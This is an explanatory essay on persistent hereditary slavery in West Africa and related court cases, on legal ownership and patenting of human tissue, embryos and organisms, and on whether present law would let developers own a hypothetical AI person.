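Nobody knows why slavery by descent persists where it is illegal, partly because estimates of its extent cover different groups. Some people live under a master's control and work for him without pay. Many more live independently but are labelled "slaves", which can bar them from marrying into other families, leading prayers or becoming village chief. A campaigning group, whose figures for Mali UN experts often repeat, estimates that about 800,000 people there are considered slaves by birth, of whom about 200,000 are under a master's direct control. For Niger, published figures range from about 43,000 to about 870,000, and the higher one probably includes many people who are labelled slaves but have no master.

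The best-known estimates for Mauritania, from an Australian foundation's Global Slavery Index, are about 155,000 people in slavery in 2014, 43,000 in 2016, 90,000 in 2018 and 149,000 in the 2023 edition. Slavery can hardly have fallen by almost three-quarters in two years and then more than tripled, so most of the change must come from the method. The index also counts forced marriage and forced labour unrelated to descent. Perhaps 40% of Mauritanians are Haratine, but most Haratine have no master.

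### Hadijatou Mani Koraou v. Niger

Hadijatou Mani Koraou was the daughter of slaves. In 1996, when she was twelve, a man sold her to Souleymane Naroua, a 46-year-old chief, for 240,000 CFA francs (about $470). The sale followed a custom called *wahiya*, in which a man, who may already have the four wives Islam allows, buys a girl as a servant and concubine, or "fifth wife". Naroua first raped her before she was thirteen, according to *Hadijatou Mani Koraou v The Republic of Niger* (2008), a judgment of the ECOWAS Community Court of Justice, a West African regional court. She worked in his house and fields for about nine years and had four children by him, two of whom survived.

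Niger made slavery a crime in 2003. Two years later Naroua signed a certificate declaring that the woman he held as a slave was free and "nobody's slave", and the village chief stamped it. When she tried to leave, Naroua said she was his wife. She left anyway, on the pretext of visiting her sick mother, and asked a local tribunal to confirm that she could live where she liked. The tribunal found that they had never married, because Naroua had paid no dowry and there had been no ceremony, but a higher court overturned this. Niger's supreme court then sent the case back on procedural grounds without discussing slavery.

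Meanwhile she married another man, and Naroua reported her for bigamy. A criminal court sentenced her, her husband and her brother to six months in prison, and she spent two months in jail before an appeal court released her. Naroua no longer had a legal power to recover a slave who left, but his claim to be her husband was nearly as effective, because it let him in effect use the criminal courts to punish her for leaving.

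Niger told the regional court that she had been Naroua's wife and had lived with him "more or less in happiness". It also argued that she had applied too late, because by then she was free. The judges rejected both arguments. They applied the 1926 definition of slavery and the signs of it that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used, such as control of movement, control of sexuality, violence and forced labour. They found clear evidence of slavery in the sale and the years of unpaid work. They also inferred that Naroua had intended to exercise an owner's powers, even after he signed the certificate.

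The court held Niger liable for its "tolerance, passivity, inaction", although the state itself had not bought or held her. It pointed to what officials had done when they learned of her situation. A judge in Niger should have started a prosecution, but had instead remarked that a free man may marry a slave woman if he cannot afford a free one and fears temptation. A prefect had told those involved in the dispute, "I cannot do anything, you must leave." On 27 October 2008 the court ordered Niger to pay her 10 million CFA francs (about $20,000), a fifth of what she had asked for.

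The court was less convincing on her other claims. It agreed that she had suffered discrimination, but blamed only Naroua, who was not a party to the case. Yet Naroua had also enslaved her, and the court held Niger responsible for failing to act against that. It is hard to see why the same reasoning did not apply to the discrimination. The court also refused to call her detention arbitrary, because a court had ordered it, although the bigamy charge assumed a marriage that Naroua had declined to perform.

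### Mauritania's laws and two brothers

Mauritania abolished slavery in 1981 by an ordinance that set no punishment for keeping a slave. It promised compensation to "those entitled" without specifying whether this meant masters or slaves, and no government paid any. A 2007 law made slavery a crime punishable by five to ten years in prison. A 2015 law doubled those terms, removed any time limit on prosecution and set up special courts.

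Said Ould Salem was born in 2000 and his brother Yarg in 2003, to a Haratine mother whom the El Hassine family held as a slave. According to ACERWC, Said herded the family's camels, and Yarg cooked, cleaned and helped with the herd. They worked seven days a week without pay and ate leftovers. The family beat them, kept them out of school and called them "slave" instead of using their names.

In April 2011 Said escaped and went to the police with his aunt. That November a court convicted Ahmed Ould El Hassine of holding the boys in slavery and sentenced him to two years, three years less than the legal minimum. Four of his brothers received suspended sentences, and the court acquitted his sister. The boys' mother, whose own enslavement had made them slaves, received a suspended sentence for helping to deprive them of their liberty, and the same fine as the master, about $1,500. Ahmed was out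 on bail within four months of his conviction, and the authorities later said they could not find him. Four years after the trial, the appeal court had still not heard the case.

Minority Rights Group International and SOS-Esclaves took the boys' case to the African Committee of Experts on the Rights and Welfare of the Child (ACERWC). Mauritania replied that there was "no phenomenon of slavery" in the country, but also listed the laws it had passed against it. It said that prosecutors had opposed bail and that the government could not interfere with judges. The committee answered that a state is a single entity under international law and cannot blame one of its branches for its failures. It judged Mauritania's efforts by their results. No authority had intervened for eleven years, and a relative had started the domestic case. Committee members who visited in March 2017 found slavery widespread,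 though to varying degrees. By then the appeal court had ruled in the boys' favour, but the committee held that this did not cancel the earlier violations.

The committee found that Mauritania had violated nine articles of the African children's charter, including those on discrimination, education and child labour. But it rejected a claim under the article on the sale, trafficking and abduction of children, because the organisations had not shown how it applied. Trafficking laws usually apply to a transaction or a journey, and the brothers' case involved neither, since they were slaves from birth. The committee also cited the 1956 convention's clause on parents who hand over a child for exploitation. That clause fits the case poorly for the same reason, and the 1926 definition of slavery describes the brothers' position better.

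The African Committee of Experts on the Rights and Welfare of the Child (ACERWC) recommended that Mauritania prosecute every family member involved, impose at least the minimum sentence, compensate the brothers, give them identity papers and schooling, and survey how many other children were in slavery. Unlike the West African court, it did not set an amount for the compensation. Anti-Slavery International welcomed the decision when the committee announced it in January 2018, but pointed out that the former master had still not faced justice.

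The committee knew of only this one conviction under the 2007 law. It also cited an Amnesty International finding that at least six slavery cases had gone to prosecutors between 2010 and 2014, with no rulings by the end of that period. The special courts have done somewhat better. In 2016 the Néma court sentenced two men to five years in prison, with four years suspended, and in 2018 the Nouadhibou court imposed sentences of ten and twenty years. Even if the index's lowest figure, 43,000, is several times too high, so few convictions give a master little reason to fear prison.

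### Refusing the status in Mali

Since about 2018, many people of slave descent in the Kayes region of western Mali have publicly refused to be called slaves or perform customary duties, such as cooking and slaughtering animals at other families' ceremonies. A movement called Ganbanaaxu, from a Soninke phrase about equality, used social media to spread the idea. Village leaders responded by barring these families from wells, shops and farmland. In September 2020, a mob in the village of Djandjoumé beat four anti-slavery activists to death. UN experts have reported that more than 3,000 people had to flee their homes.

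Many of these families had no master in the full sense. Other people attacked them for rejecting their inherited rank, which suggests that people find the rank worth defending even where it brings them little labour. The rank determines who can hold land and office in the village, and if one family rejects it safely, others may do the same.

Mali long had no law specifically against slavery by descent, and prosecutors usually charged attackers with offences such as assault. A new penal code made the practice a crime in December 2024. This should help with cases like the killings, where the culprits can be identified. A boycott is harder to prosecute because each shopkeeper can claim he was only choosing his customers.

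### Jail terms for Mauritanian campaigners

The Initiative for the Resurgence of the Abolitionist Movement (IRA) is Mauritania's most prominent anti-slavery group. On 4 February 2026 it alleged that a couple in the capital, Nouakchott, were keeping a Haratine girl in domestic bondage, and it circulated videos of her. ProtectDefenders.eu's *Repression for those acting against slavery and racial discrimination* names her as Nouha Mohamed, aged eleven. The police briefly detained the suspects. According to CIVICUS Monitor, prosecutors said that the activists had fabricated the evidence. The police then began arresting IRA members.

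On 13 August a criminal court sentenced three IRA officials to four years in prison and released three other defendants, according to Alakhbar's *إدانة ثلاثة من مسؤولي "إيرا" الحقوقية بالسجن 4 سنوات* (2026). Twelve days later another IRA member, the journalist Warda Ahmed Souleymane, was sentenced to five years, three of them to be served, according to CRIDEM's *Warda Ahmed Souleymane condamnée*.

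IRA's leader, the member of parliament Biram Dah Abeid, said in a statement printed in L'Authentic's *Les défenseurs des droits de l’homme en danger en Mauritanie* that the August verdict rested on an article of the cybercrime law against publishing pictures of people without their knowledge in order to harm them. He said the officials had filmed an interview with the girl and given it to prosecutors with their complaint. If he is right about the charge, the court could convict the officials without deciding whether she was a slave. The prosecutors may have had good grounds to doubt IRA's story, but few neighbours or relatives will report a master if a failed accusation can lead to four years in prison, twice the sentence Ahmed Ould El Hassine received for holding two children.

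Two IRA members of parliament also received prison sentences. One of them, Mariem Cheikh Dieng, had complained in an April live stream about the treatment of the detained activists, according to MENA Rights Group's *Mauritanian abolitionist MP Mariem Dieng stripped of her civil and political rights*. An appeal court halved their four-year terms in July, and the president later pardoned them, but they still lost their seats, as CRIDEM's *Déchéance de deux députées IRA* reported in October. The three officials were still in prison in early November, when police broke up a sit-in for their release and beat some protesters and journalists, according to L'Authentic's *Les militants d’IRA durement réprimés lors d’une manifestation pacifique*.

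Mauritania's government can cite strong laws, special courts and a planned national dialogue in which slavery is a main topic. In an interview reprinted in CRIDEM's *Mauritanie : les stigmates de l’esclavage demeurent* on 2 December 2026, the Mauritanian lawyer Lô Gourmo Abdoul credited the government for the laws but said the main challenge now is to apply them.

### The petition against the UN declaration

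Mauritanian activists also objected to the UN General Assembly's declaration of March 2026, which called the enslavement of Africans the gravest crime against humanity. According to Aqlame's *منظمات حقوقية موريتانية تطالب الأمم المتحدة بمراجعة قرارها بشأن جبر أضرار العبودية* (2026), they complained in a petition of 19 June that the declaration ignored the slave trades across the Sahara and to the Middle East, as well as slavery within Africa. The signatories include Abeid and the heads of SOS-Esclaves and the Mauritanian branch of Ganbanaaxu. They support reparations for the descendants of people shipped across the Atlantic, but ask the UN to annul the declaration and the African Union to review a related decision of February 2025.

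The petition cites an estimate that traders took about 17 million people from Africa to the north and east between the seventh and twentieth centuries. That figure is much less certain than those for the Atlantic, because caravans left far fewer records than ships did, but the objection does not depend on the figure. A resolution may deal with only one crime, but this one ranked crimes, so it needed to consider the others. Annulling it still seems excessive, because the General Assembly could adopt a second resolution on what the first left out. The second would also have to deal with governments that are failing to protect people enslaved today.

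### What ended it elsewhere

In the spring of 1905, slaves around Banamba, a market town in what is now Mali, began to leave their masters in large numbers. French officials at first tried to keep them there, then in 1906 let them go. Historians estimate that several hundred thousand people, perhaps a million, left their masters in French West Africa over the next few years. France banned the slave trade there in December 1905, after the departures had begun, but the decree did not free people who were already enslaved. The decree mattered less than the officials' decision to let people leave and the villages and farmland that many could return to.

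The British abolished the legal status of slavery in northern Nigeria and declared children born after March 1901 free, but slavery survived there into the 1930s. The high commissioner, Frederick Lugard, feared that farming would collapse if slaves left, and his officials discouraged them from leaving, partly by denying runaways land. Many stayed and bought their freedom in instalments.

This comparison suggests that access to land mattered more than the wording of the law, although the two colonies differed in other ways. Many of the people who left Banamba had been captured and remembered where they came from. People born into slavery had no other home, and more of them stayed near their masters as tenants. This helps explain why hereditary slavery has lasted longest.

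Income can have the same effect as land. Droughts from the late 1960s killed much of Mauritania's livestock, and masters who could no longer feed their dependants let many of them go. Thousands of Haratine moved to Nouakchott and found paid work, some years before the 1981 ordinance. Most remained poor and still faced the stigma, but they no longer worked for a master.

Law and enforcement still matter for people who have somewhere to go. Said had an aunt who would take him to the police. Hadijatou Mani Koraou could go to her father's family, but a court still interfered with her freedom after she reached them.

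## Can anyone own a human embryo, organism or tissue today?

No country's law now lets anyone own a human being after birth. People and companies can own some tissue taken from human bodies and patent some human cells. Frozen embryos have no settled legal status, and different American courts have called them property, children or something in between.

Samuel Marksberry had title to Pen's living body, and abolition ended that right. Title to removed tissue covers things such as a blood sample or a spleen in a jar. A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from the application, and it does not give the holder possession of anything. In 1988, for example, Harvard patented a mouse engineered to develop cancer. A laboratory that bought one of these mice owned it, but the patent could stop the laboratory from breeding more.

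| | Engineered mouse | Human being |
|---|---|---|
| Title to the living body | Whoever bought or bred it | Nobody |
| Title to removed tissue | Usually the mouse's owner | Varies, and often not the patient |
| Patent on the whole organism | Possible | Barred in the US, the EU and Australia |
| Patent on cells grown from it | Possible | Possible, within limits |

A patent on something that reproduces is closer to ownership than most patents. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought soybeans from a grain elevator, planted them and saved seed from the crop. He owned the beans, but many contained a trait Monsanto had patented. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that he infringed the patent by growing new beans from them. By the same reasoning, a patent on a kind of human being could give its holder a say over the children of such people, much as slaveowners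 claimed the children of enslaved women as "natural increase".

### Patents on human beings

American patent law needed no rule about people until it allowed patents on living things. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980) the Supreme Court let a scientist patent a bacterium he had engineered to break down oil. Since then, whether an invention is alive has not affected its eligibility for a patent, according to *Patent Eligible Subject Matter*, a chapter of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners. *The Evolution of Patents on Life* (Woessner, 2001) begins its history of patents on higher animals with a decision about altered oysters, which the office's appeal board issued on 3 April 1987.

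That month the office announced that it would consider patents on animals but not on people. In its notice, which USPTO (2021) reprinted, the office wrote that the Constitution prohibits a "limited, but exclusive property right in a human being". It advised applicants to add the word "non-human" to any claim that might otherwise cover people.

The notice did not name a clause of the Constitution, though the Thirteenth Amendment is the obvious candidate. The argument that a patent on a human being would violate that amendment is weakened by the fact that a patent does not entitle anyone to hold a person or make them work. A better argument is that the patent holder could forbid others to "make" more people of the patented kind, which would include having children.

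In 1997 the cell biologist Stuart Newman tested the rule by applying, with the activist Jeremy Rifkin, for a patent on chimeras, organisms that mix human cells with those of another animal. Newman had not made any and did not want to. A patent would have let him block such work for twenty years, and a refusal would have made it harder for anyone else to get a similar patent. The patent office refused, partly because the claims, on their broadest reasonable reading, covered a human being. In 2003 an examiner also relied on an old doctrine that an invention must be beneficial, the closest thing to a moral test in American patent law. Newman did not take the final refusal to court, and the office never specified how many human cells would make an organism human.

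In 2011 Congress wrote the ban into section 33 of the America Invents Act, which prohibits patents on claims "directed to or encompassing a human organism". This changed the legal basis for refusals more than practice, and Congress did not define "human organism". Torrance (2015), in *A Natural Experiment on Innovation Without Patents*, thought it was too early to know how far the section reached, but noted that companies were finding it increasingly hard to enforce patents related to the human body in court.

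Article 5 of Directive 98/44, the European Union's 1998 law on biotechnological inventions, bars patents on the human body "at the various stages of its formation and development" but allows them on elements isolated from it, including genes. Article 6 bars patents on inventions whose commercial use would be contrary to public order or morality. Its examples include human cloning, changes to human genes that children would inherit, and industrial or commercial uses of human embryos.

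Oliver Brüstle, a German neuroscientist, had patented nerve cells made from embryonic stem cells, which he hoped would treat diseases such as Parkinson's. Greenpeace challenged the patent. In *Brüstle v. Greenpeace* (2011) the EU's Court of Justice held that nobody could patent an invention that required destroying human embryos first, even if the patent did not mention the embryos. The court counted every fertilised human egg as an embryo, as well as unfertilised eggs that scientists had stimulated to divide. The ruling removed the right to keep competitors out, but did not prohibit the research or the sale of the cells.

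In *International Stem Cell* (2014) the same court narrowed its definition. The company had worked with unfertilised eggs that begin to divide but, as far as scientists knew, could not develop to term. The court held that such an egg is not an embryo unless it has the "inherent capacity of developing into a human being".

Section 18(2) of Australia's Patents Act 1990 excludes "human beings, and the biological processes for their generation" from patenting. This exclusion is broader than the American rule because it covers some methods as well as organisms. In 2004 Australia's patent office applied it to a method of growing embryos for in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

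Some limits on patenting human material have nothing to do with owning people. Myriad Genetics held patents on two isolated genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, some variants of which greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. People did not infringe the patents by having these genes, but Myriad could stop other laboratories from isolating them to test for the variants. In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a natural stretch of DNA does not become an invention because someone has isolated it, reasoning that would apply equally to genes from plants and other animals. Myriad could still claim synthetic versions that do not occur in nature.

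### John Moore's spleen

In 1976 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia. By Moore's account, his doctor, David Golde, had already arranged to use part of the spleen for research. Over the next seven years Golde had Moore travel from Seattle to give samples of blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. Golde and a colleague used Moore's cells to create a cell line, a culture that keeps dividing in the laboratory. The university patented it in 1984, and a biotechnology company agreed to pay at least $330,000 for access to the materials and research. Moore said nobody had told him about any of this.

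Moore sued for conversion, which means wrongly taking or using someone else's property. His claim was origin-based because he argued that he owned the cells and therefore had a right in what came from them. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court rejected this claim but let him sue Golde for concealing research and financial interests.

Justice Edward Panelli, writing for the majority, found no earlier decision that supported Moore. California's statutes left patients little control over tissue after its removal. Conversion also makes innocent users liable, so scientists who received a sample in good faith might have to pay a patient they had never heard of. Panelli added that the patented cell line was distinct from the cells in Moore's spleen because it was a product of the researchers' ingenuity.

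The researchers could keep their patent because a patent depends on the invention, whoever owned the raw material. Someone who steals iron and uses it to invent a new alloy owes the owner for the iron but may still be able to patent the alloy. Even if Moore had won, he might have received only damages for the use of his cells. California's judges favoured the people who had done the work over Moore, the source of the cells, whereas Kentucky's judges had given Pen's children to the person with rights in Pen, their source.

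Justice Stanley Mosk dissented, arguing that Moore had at least the right to do with his own tissue whatever the defendants did with it. He called slavery the most abhorrent form of exploiting a body "for the sole benefit of another person", and wrote that its spectre haunted the laboratories and boardrooms of biotechnology.

The comparison with slavery is too strong for Moore's case, since he could have stopped giving samples and nobody forced him to work. Justice Allen Broussard made a point in his partial dissent that is harder to answer. He wrote that if a drug company had stolen the cells from the university's laboratory, the university could surely have sued for conversion. The majority had therefore shown only that Moore did not own the removed cells, not that such cells cannot be property.

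Courts sometimes let patients own what comes from their bodies. In *Yearworth v. North Bristol NHS Trust* (2009), the English Court of Appeal held that six men owned the sperm a hospital had stored for them before their cancer treatment. They could therefore sue the hospital for carelessly letting it thaw, which destroyed it.

### The Heidemann embryos

A frozen embryo is harder to classify than a spleen because it could become a person. *You're getting a divorce. What happens to the frozen embryo?* (Sweet, 2026) reports that the United States has more than a million frozen embryos and that people have filed over 500 lawsuits about them since 1980. The highest courts of nine states have ruled on disputes between intended parents but have not agreed on a standard.

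Honeyhline and Jason Heidemann of Virginia froze two embryos in 2015 and divorced in 2018. Their settlement kept the embryos in storage until the couple agreed what to do with them or a court decided. She later wanted to use them because cancer treatment had made her infertile. He refused, and his lawyer argued that he did not want to be forced to become a biological father, according to Insurance Journal. The court could no longer divide the couple's marital property, so she sued under Virginia's partition law, which lets a judge divide "goods or chattels" between joint owners, or sell them and divide the money.

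Judge Richard Gardiner first dismissed the suit, then changed his mind two months later. His reasoning in Fairfax County Circuit Court's *Honeyhline Heidemann v. Jason Heidemann* (2023) was roughly this:

1. The partition law covers movable goods even when the owners are not dividing any land. The 1849 version covered "slaves, goods or chattels", and Virginia by then treated slaves as personal property separate from land.
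2. No Virginia or federal law prohibits the sale of human embryos.
3. So embryos can be valued and sold, and may count as "goods or chattels".

He also pointed out that the couple's settlement listed the embryos under "Division of Personal Property".

Barakat (2023), in *Judge's use of slavery law to rule that frozen embryos are 'chattel'*, reports that neither side's lawyers had raised slavery, and quotes one legal scholar who called the ruling "repulsive". A commentary on JD Supra called the precedent problematic but blamed the couple for leaving the question open in their settlement. Slave law mattered less to the result than the headlines suggested. Gardiner used it to show that the partition law was not limited to goods found on land, and did not argue that an embryo resembles a slave.

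His second step is weaker. It resembles James Wallace's argument in Somerset's case, which Lord Mansfield rejected by holding that only positive law could support slavery. Mansfield's rule protects persons, and Virginia's courts had not decided whether an embryo is one. But the lack of a ban on selling embryos may mean only that legislators had never considered such sales.

Judge Dontae Bugg later took over the case and ruled against Honeyhline Heidemann in March 2025. In Fairfax County Circuit Court's *Honeyhline Heidemann v. Jason Heidemann* (2025) he objected to Gardiner's use of a law from before the Thirteenth Amendment. Legislators had deleted the word "slaves" to "excise a lawless blight", he wrote, and this supported the principle that human beings, "and by extension the embryos they have created", should not be subject to partition. His main argument, however, concerned what the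 court could actually do:

1. If a court cannot divide goods equally, the law's only remedy is to sell them and share the proceeds.
2. The two embryos cannot be divided equally, because each is unique.
3. The court has no accepted way to value embryos and no market in which to sell them.
4. So embryos are not "goods or chattels" under this law.

Honeyhline Heidemann had proposed valuing the embryos at what it cost to create and store them. Bugg replied that the same round of treatment had produced two other embryos, which the couple had already used, and that valuing embryos by cost ignored any difference in their chances of survival. The clinic had graded the two remaining embryos differently, and Honeyhline Heidemann preferred one of them. A doctor testified that most specialists consider it unethical to sell embryos. Bugg also found no case in which an American court had ordered such a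 sale.

Parts of this argument would also exclude ordinary goods from partition. Bugg noted that the law requires a real estate appraiser, who does not value embryos, but such an appraiser does not value guitars or grandfather clocks either, and Virginia courts have dealt with both in partition cases. Paintings are unique too, as were the people whom Virginia courts once sold under this law. The 1819 version allowed a sale when slaves could not be divided equally "on account of the nature of the property". The strongest part of Bugg's argument is that a court should not auction embryos. His point about the word "slaves" is more a moral conclusion than evidence of what legislators intended, since the legislators who deleted it in the nineteenth century cannot have been thinking about frozen embryos.

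Bugg accepted that embryos "give rise to ownership interests" and did not declare them to be persons. Virginia courts can also decide who gets an embryo in a divorce. In *Jessee v. Jessee* (2021), the Court of Appeals of Virginia reversed an award of an embryo to the wife because the trial judge had not used the right test. Under that test, as Bugg explains it, a judge follows the couple's earlier agreement if there is one, and otherwise weighs each side's interests, including whether the person who wants the embryo could have biological children another way. Bugg held that the test did not apply to a partition suit and left the legislature to fill the gap. His ruling kept the embryos in storage, which in practice gave Jason Heidemann a veto.

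Courthouse News' *Virginia judge* (2025) quotes her lawyer as saying he would "consider our options on appeal" after the final order. BioNews reported this as a plan to appeal, but no appellate ruling appears to have followed.

Other American courts and legislatures have reached different positions. In *York v. Jones* (1989), a federal court in Virginia let a couple sue for their embryo as property when a clinic refused to transfer it. Tennessee's supreme court held in *Davis v. Davis* (1992) that embryos are neither persons nor property but deserve special respect because they could become people. The Louisiana statute that Bugg quotes calls an embryo "a biological human being" that neither the clinic nor the donors own. In 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court counted frozen embryos as "children" under the state's wrongful death law, a ruling that McMichael describes as a significant shift in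 the legal treatment of IVF. Weinstock (2026) reports in *IVF Patients, Doctors Navigate Fetal Personhood Laws' Unknowns* that fetal personhood laws in several states have left patients and clinics confused and worried.

If an embryo is a child, nobody can own it, but a court may still have to decide whether one parent can implant it against the other's wishes. A divorced woman in Texas tried to stop her former husband from getting her frozen embryos by arguing that they were children, not property. The state's supreme court declined to hear her case.

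### A person born through a patented process

Suppose a company patents a way of growing embryos that makes IVF more likely to succeed. A clinic uses it, and a girl, Clara, is born. The company can sell its patent, pledge it to a bank or license it to other clinics, and it can sue a clinic that uses the process without permission. But it cannot keep Clara, sell her, take her wages or charge her for having children. If the clinic never paid for a licence, only the clinic owes the company money.

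The company might argue, as James Gholson did in Virginia in 1832, that whoever pays to bring a child into existence deserves something in return. Today a patent can reward the company for its process without giving it any claim on the child. The company probably could not patent the process in Australia, and the EU would refuse a patent if the process involved cloning Clara or changing genes she could pass on.

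A patent on a process could, by contrast, cover a calf born through it. Under Article 8 of the EU directive, a patent on a process for producing living material with particular characteristics also covers the material the process directly produces and any descendants that keep those characteristics. A patent on a way of producing disease-resistant calves might therefore also cover their disease-resistant offspring. American law also lets a patent holder sue someone who, without permission, sells or uses a product made by a patented process.

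Article 8 does not expressly exempt people, although Article 9, on patented genetic information, exempts the human body. A court would almost certainly read the same exemption into Article 8, because Article 5 prevents anyone from patenting the human body at any stage. But Clara, like the calf, was born through a patented process, and the only reason the patent does not extend to her is that she is human.

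### Human beings and other animals

All of these rules separate the means of producing a person from the person. A company can own an incubator, patent a culture method and employ the scientists who use both without acquiring any right to the child. The rules also depend on species. The terms "human being", "human organism" and "human body" apply regardless of what the entity can think or feel. Nobody can patent a newly fertilised human egg in the United States, the EU or Australia, even though it has no nerve cells, while in most countries someone can own an adult chimpanzee, which can feel pain and solve problems.

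The test in *International Stem Cell* concerns only the capacity to develop into a human being. Article 6 of the EU directive is a better example of a rule based on what an animal can feel. It bars patents on ways of changing an animal's genes that are likely to make it suffer without substantial medical benefit, and on the animals that result. Even when the EU refuses a patent, the animal still has an owner.

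In 2022 lawyers asked New York's highest court to grant Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, habeas corpus, the same writ that had brought Somerset before Lord Mansfield. They presented evidence of her intelligence and self-awareness. The court refused by five votes to two, holding that the writ protects human beings.

A rule based on species protects newborns and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who might fail a test of mental abilities. It also gives officials less room to deny that a particular group of people qualifies. But it does not explain why being human should matter so much, and it does not protect a non-human being with the same abilities as a person.

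## Would these precedents bar developers from owning an AI person?

Present law would probably let a developer keep legal control of an AI person, meaning a hypothetical AI system with the moral status of a person. Lawmakers wrote the laws against slavery to protect human beings, and an American court has refused to apply the Thirteenth Amendment to animals. The precedents do more to weaken the moral argument that paying for and creating an AI person entitles a developer to own it. Slaveowners also paid for the people they claimed and brought about their births, but abolition still rejected their title.

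Nobody has shown that any present system is a person. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. The same essay cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. This section is about what would follow if a system turned out to be a person.

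Legal personhood alone would not settle whether developers could own an AI system. A company is a legal person, yet its shareholders can sell their shares in it or wind it up. A legislature could give an AI system the same kind of status, for example so that accident victims could sue it, and still leave the developer in full control.

### How developers hold AI systems now

A developer mainly has to protect the system's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The developer usually holds copyright in the surrounding code, treats the weights as a trade secret, and uses contracts to stop customers and staff from copying either. It is unsettled whether copyright also covers the weights, since they are set by a training process rather than chosen by a human author. Trade secret protection is weaker than ordinary title. It lets the developer sue someone who steals the weights,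 but not a rival who independently trains a similar system, and it ends once the weights become public.

Together these rights still come close to an owner's powers. The developer can run the system and keep the proceeds, sell it, pledge it to a lender, and sue over a stolen copy. The Slavery Convention of 1926 was written with human beings in mind, but if it covered AI persons, holding only copyrights and trade secrets would not exempt a developer, because the convention defines slavery by the powers someone exercises.

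### Five orcas and the Thirteenth Amendment

In 2011 an animal rights group sued SeaWorld on behalf of five orcas, arguing that the company was holding them in slavery. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in *Tilikum v. Sea World* (2012), holding that the Thirteenth Amendment protects only human beings. He relied on the *Slaughter-House Cases* of 1873, in which the Supreme Court had remarked that the word "involuntary" can apply only to humans. He also reasoned that the amendment's exception for convicted criminals makes sense only for persons, because only persons can be convicted of crimes.

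The judge used "humans" and "persons" interchangeably. This made no difference in a case about orcas, but an AI person would be a person but not a human. The Supreme Court's 1873 remark is also weak support, because the Court was distinguishing the servitude of people from servitudes over land, such as a right of way, and had no reason to consider nonhuman minds. As for the criminal exception, an AI person might well be able to understand a law, break it and suffer a penalty.

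A later court could therefore distinguish *Tilikum*, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. But most judges would probably reach the same result, because the people who ratified the amendment in 1865 meant to free human beings, and judges tend to leave changes of this size to legislatures.

### State laws against AI personhood

Several state legislatures have already acted, mostly to make sure that no court recognises an AI system as a person.

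| State | What the text does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the state's statutes, without a ban | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Bars any governmental entity from granting or recognising AI personhood | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from "person" in the state code | Law since April 2026 |
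| Oklahoma | Would have declared that AI systems are not persons | Passed the House 94 to 2, stalled in the Senate in 2026 |
| Ohio | Would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from marrying, running a company or owning property | Introduced in 2025 |
| Missouri | Would declare AI nonsentient and deny it any form of legal personhood | Introduced |

The Idaho and Utah laws are the strictest in force. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that North Dakota's bill began as a ban like Idaho's before legislators reduced it to a definition. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists AI with bodies of water, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. According to The Regulatory Review, bills in Washington and South Carolina copied the list, and legislators in most of these states did not debate AI consciousness as a separate question.

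Its count of nine states was out of date for Tennessee, which it listed as pending in June 2026. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records that the companion bill became law in April, and Orrick, a law firm that tracks AI legislation, says it took effect on 23 April. The sponsor in Oklahoma said he would look for ways to bring back some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

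The Ohio bill goes furthest. Strohacker (2025) summarises it for the legislature's research office in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, and the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* shares much of the bill's wording. When Ohio's sponsor was asked how he could know that AI would never have an inner life, he answered that human beings bear God's image. Oklahoma's sponsor had the more practical aim of stopping companies from blaming accidents on their software.

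None of these laws or bills makes a developer an owner, but they would help a developer keep an AI person by keeping it out of court. Even Alabama let people held as slaves sue for their freedom, whereas a judge in Utah could hardly hear such a suit from an AI system, since ruling for it would mean recognising it as a person. An AI person there would have to argue that the federal constitution overrides the state's law, and that argument would again have to address *Tilikum*.

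The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights organisation, has challenged the Utah law in the state's courts as vague and unconstitutional (*Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, 2025). The case was still pending in June 2026.

### The developer's claim

A developer that wanted to justify owning an AI person, rather than merely rely on the law's silence, would probably argue as follows:

1. We designed this system, paid for it and caused it to exist.
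2. Whoever designs, pays for and causes something to exist owns it.
3. So we own this system.

This is an origin-based claim, like those that Virginia's slaveholders made in 1832, and it has the same weakness. Premise 2 is a reasonable rule about software, but it assumes that the thing can be owned. Under abolition, human beings could not be owned, however much their owners had spent, and even where an owner had forced a couple together to produce the child.

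The developer needs a difference that makes premise 2 true of AI persons but false of enslaved people. There are four serious candidates.

**Unlike slaveowners, developers design the mind they would own.** In his *First Treatise of Government*, John Locke denied that a father owns his children through begetting them, because a real maker would have to fashion the living parts and fit them to their uses, and no father knows how. He concluded that human beings are the property of God, who did know how. On this view, a company that truly designed a mind would have a better claim to it than any slaveowner or parent.

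Developers probably do not qualify. They choose the data, the architecture and the training method, but often cannot explain why the finished system behaves as it does, which makes them more like the father in Locke's argument than like God. Even complete knowledge would do little to support a claim of ownership. If scientists could write a human genome from scratch and grow a baby from it in an artificial womb, they would have designed the child far more thoroughly than any parent does, but hardly anyone would think they owned it.

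Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), consider the related idea that an AI person would owe its makers so much that they could treat it as they liked. They compare such makers to parents who have a child only because they plan to kill him painlessly after nine happy years. The child would not otherwise have lived, but this does not excuse the parents. In their view, makers owe more to the persons they create than to strangers, because they are responsible for those persons' existence and much of their character.

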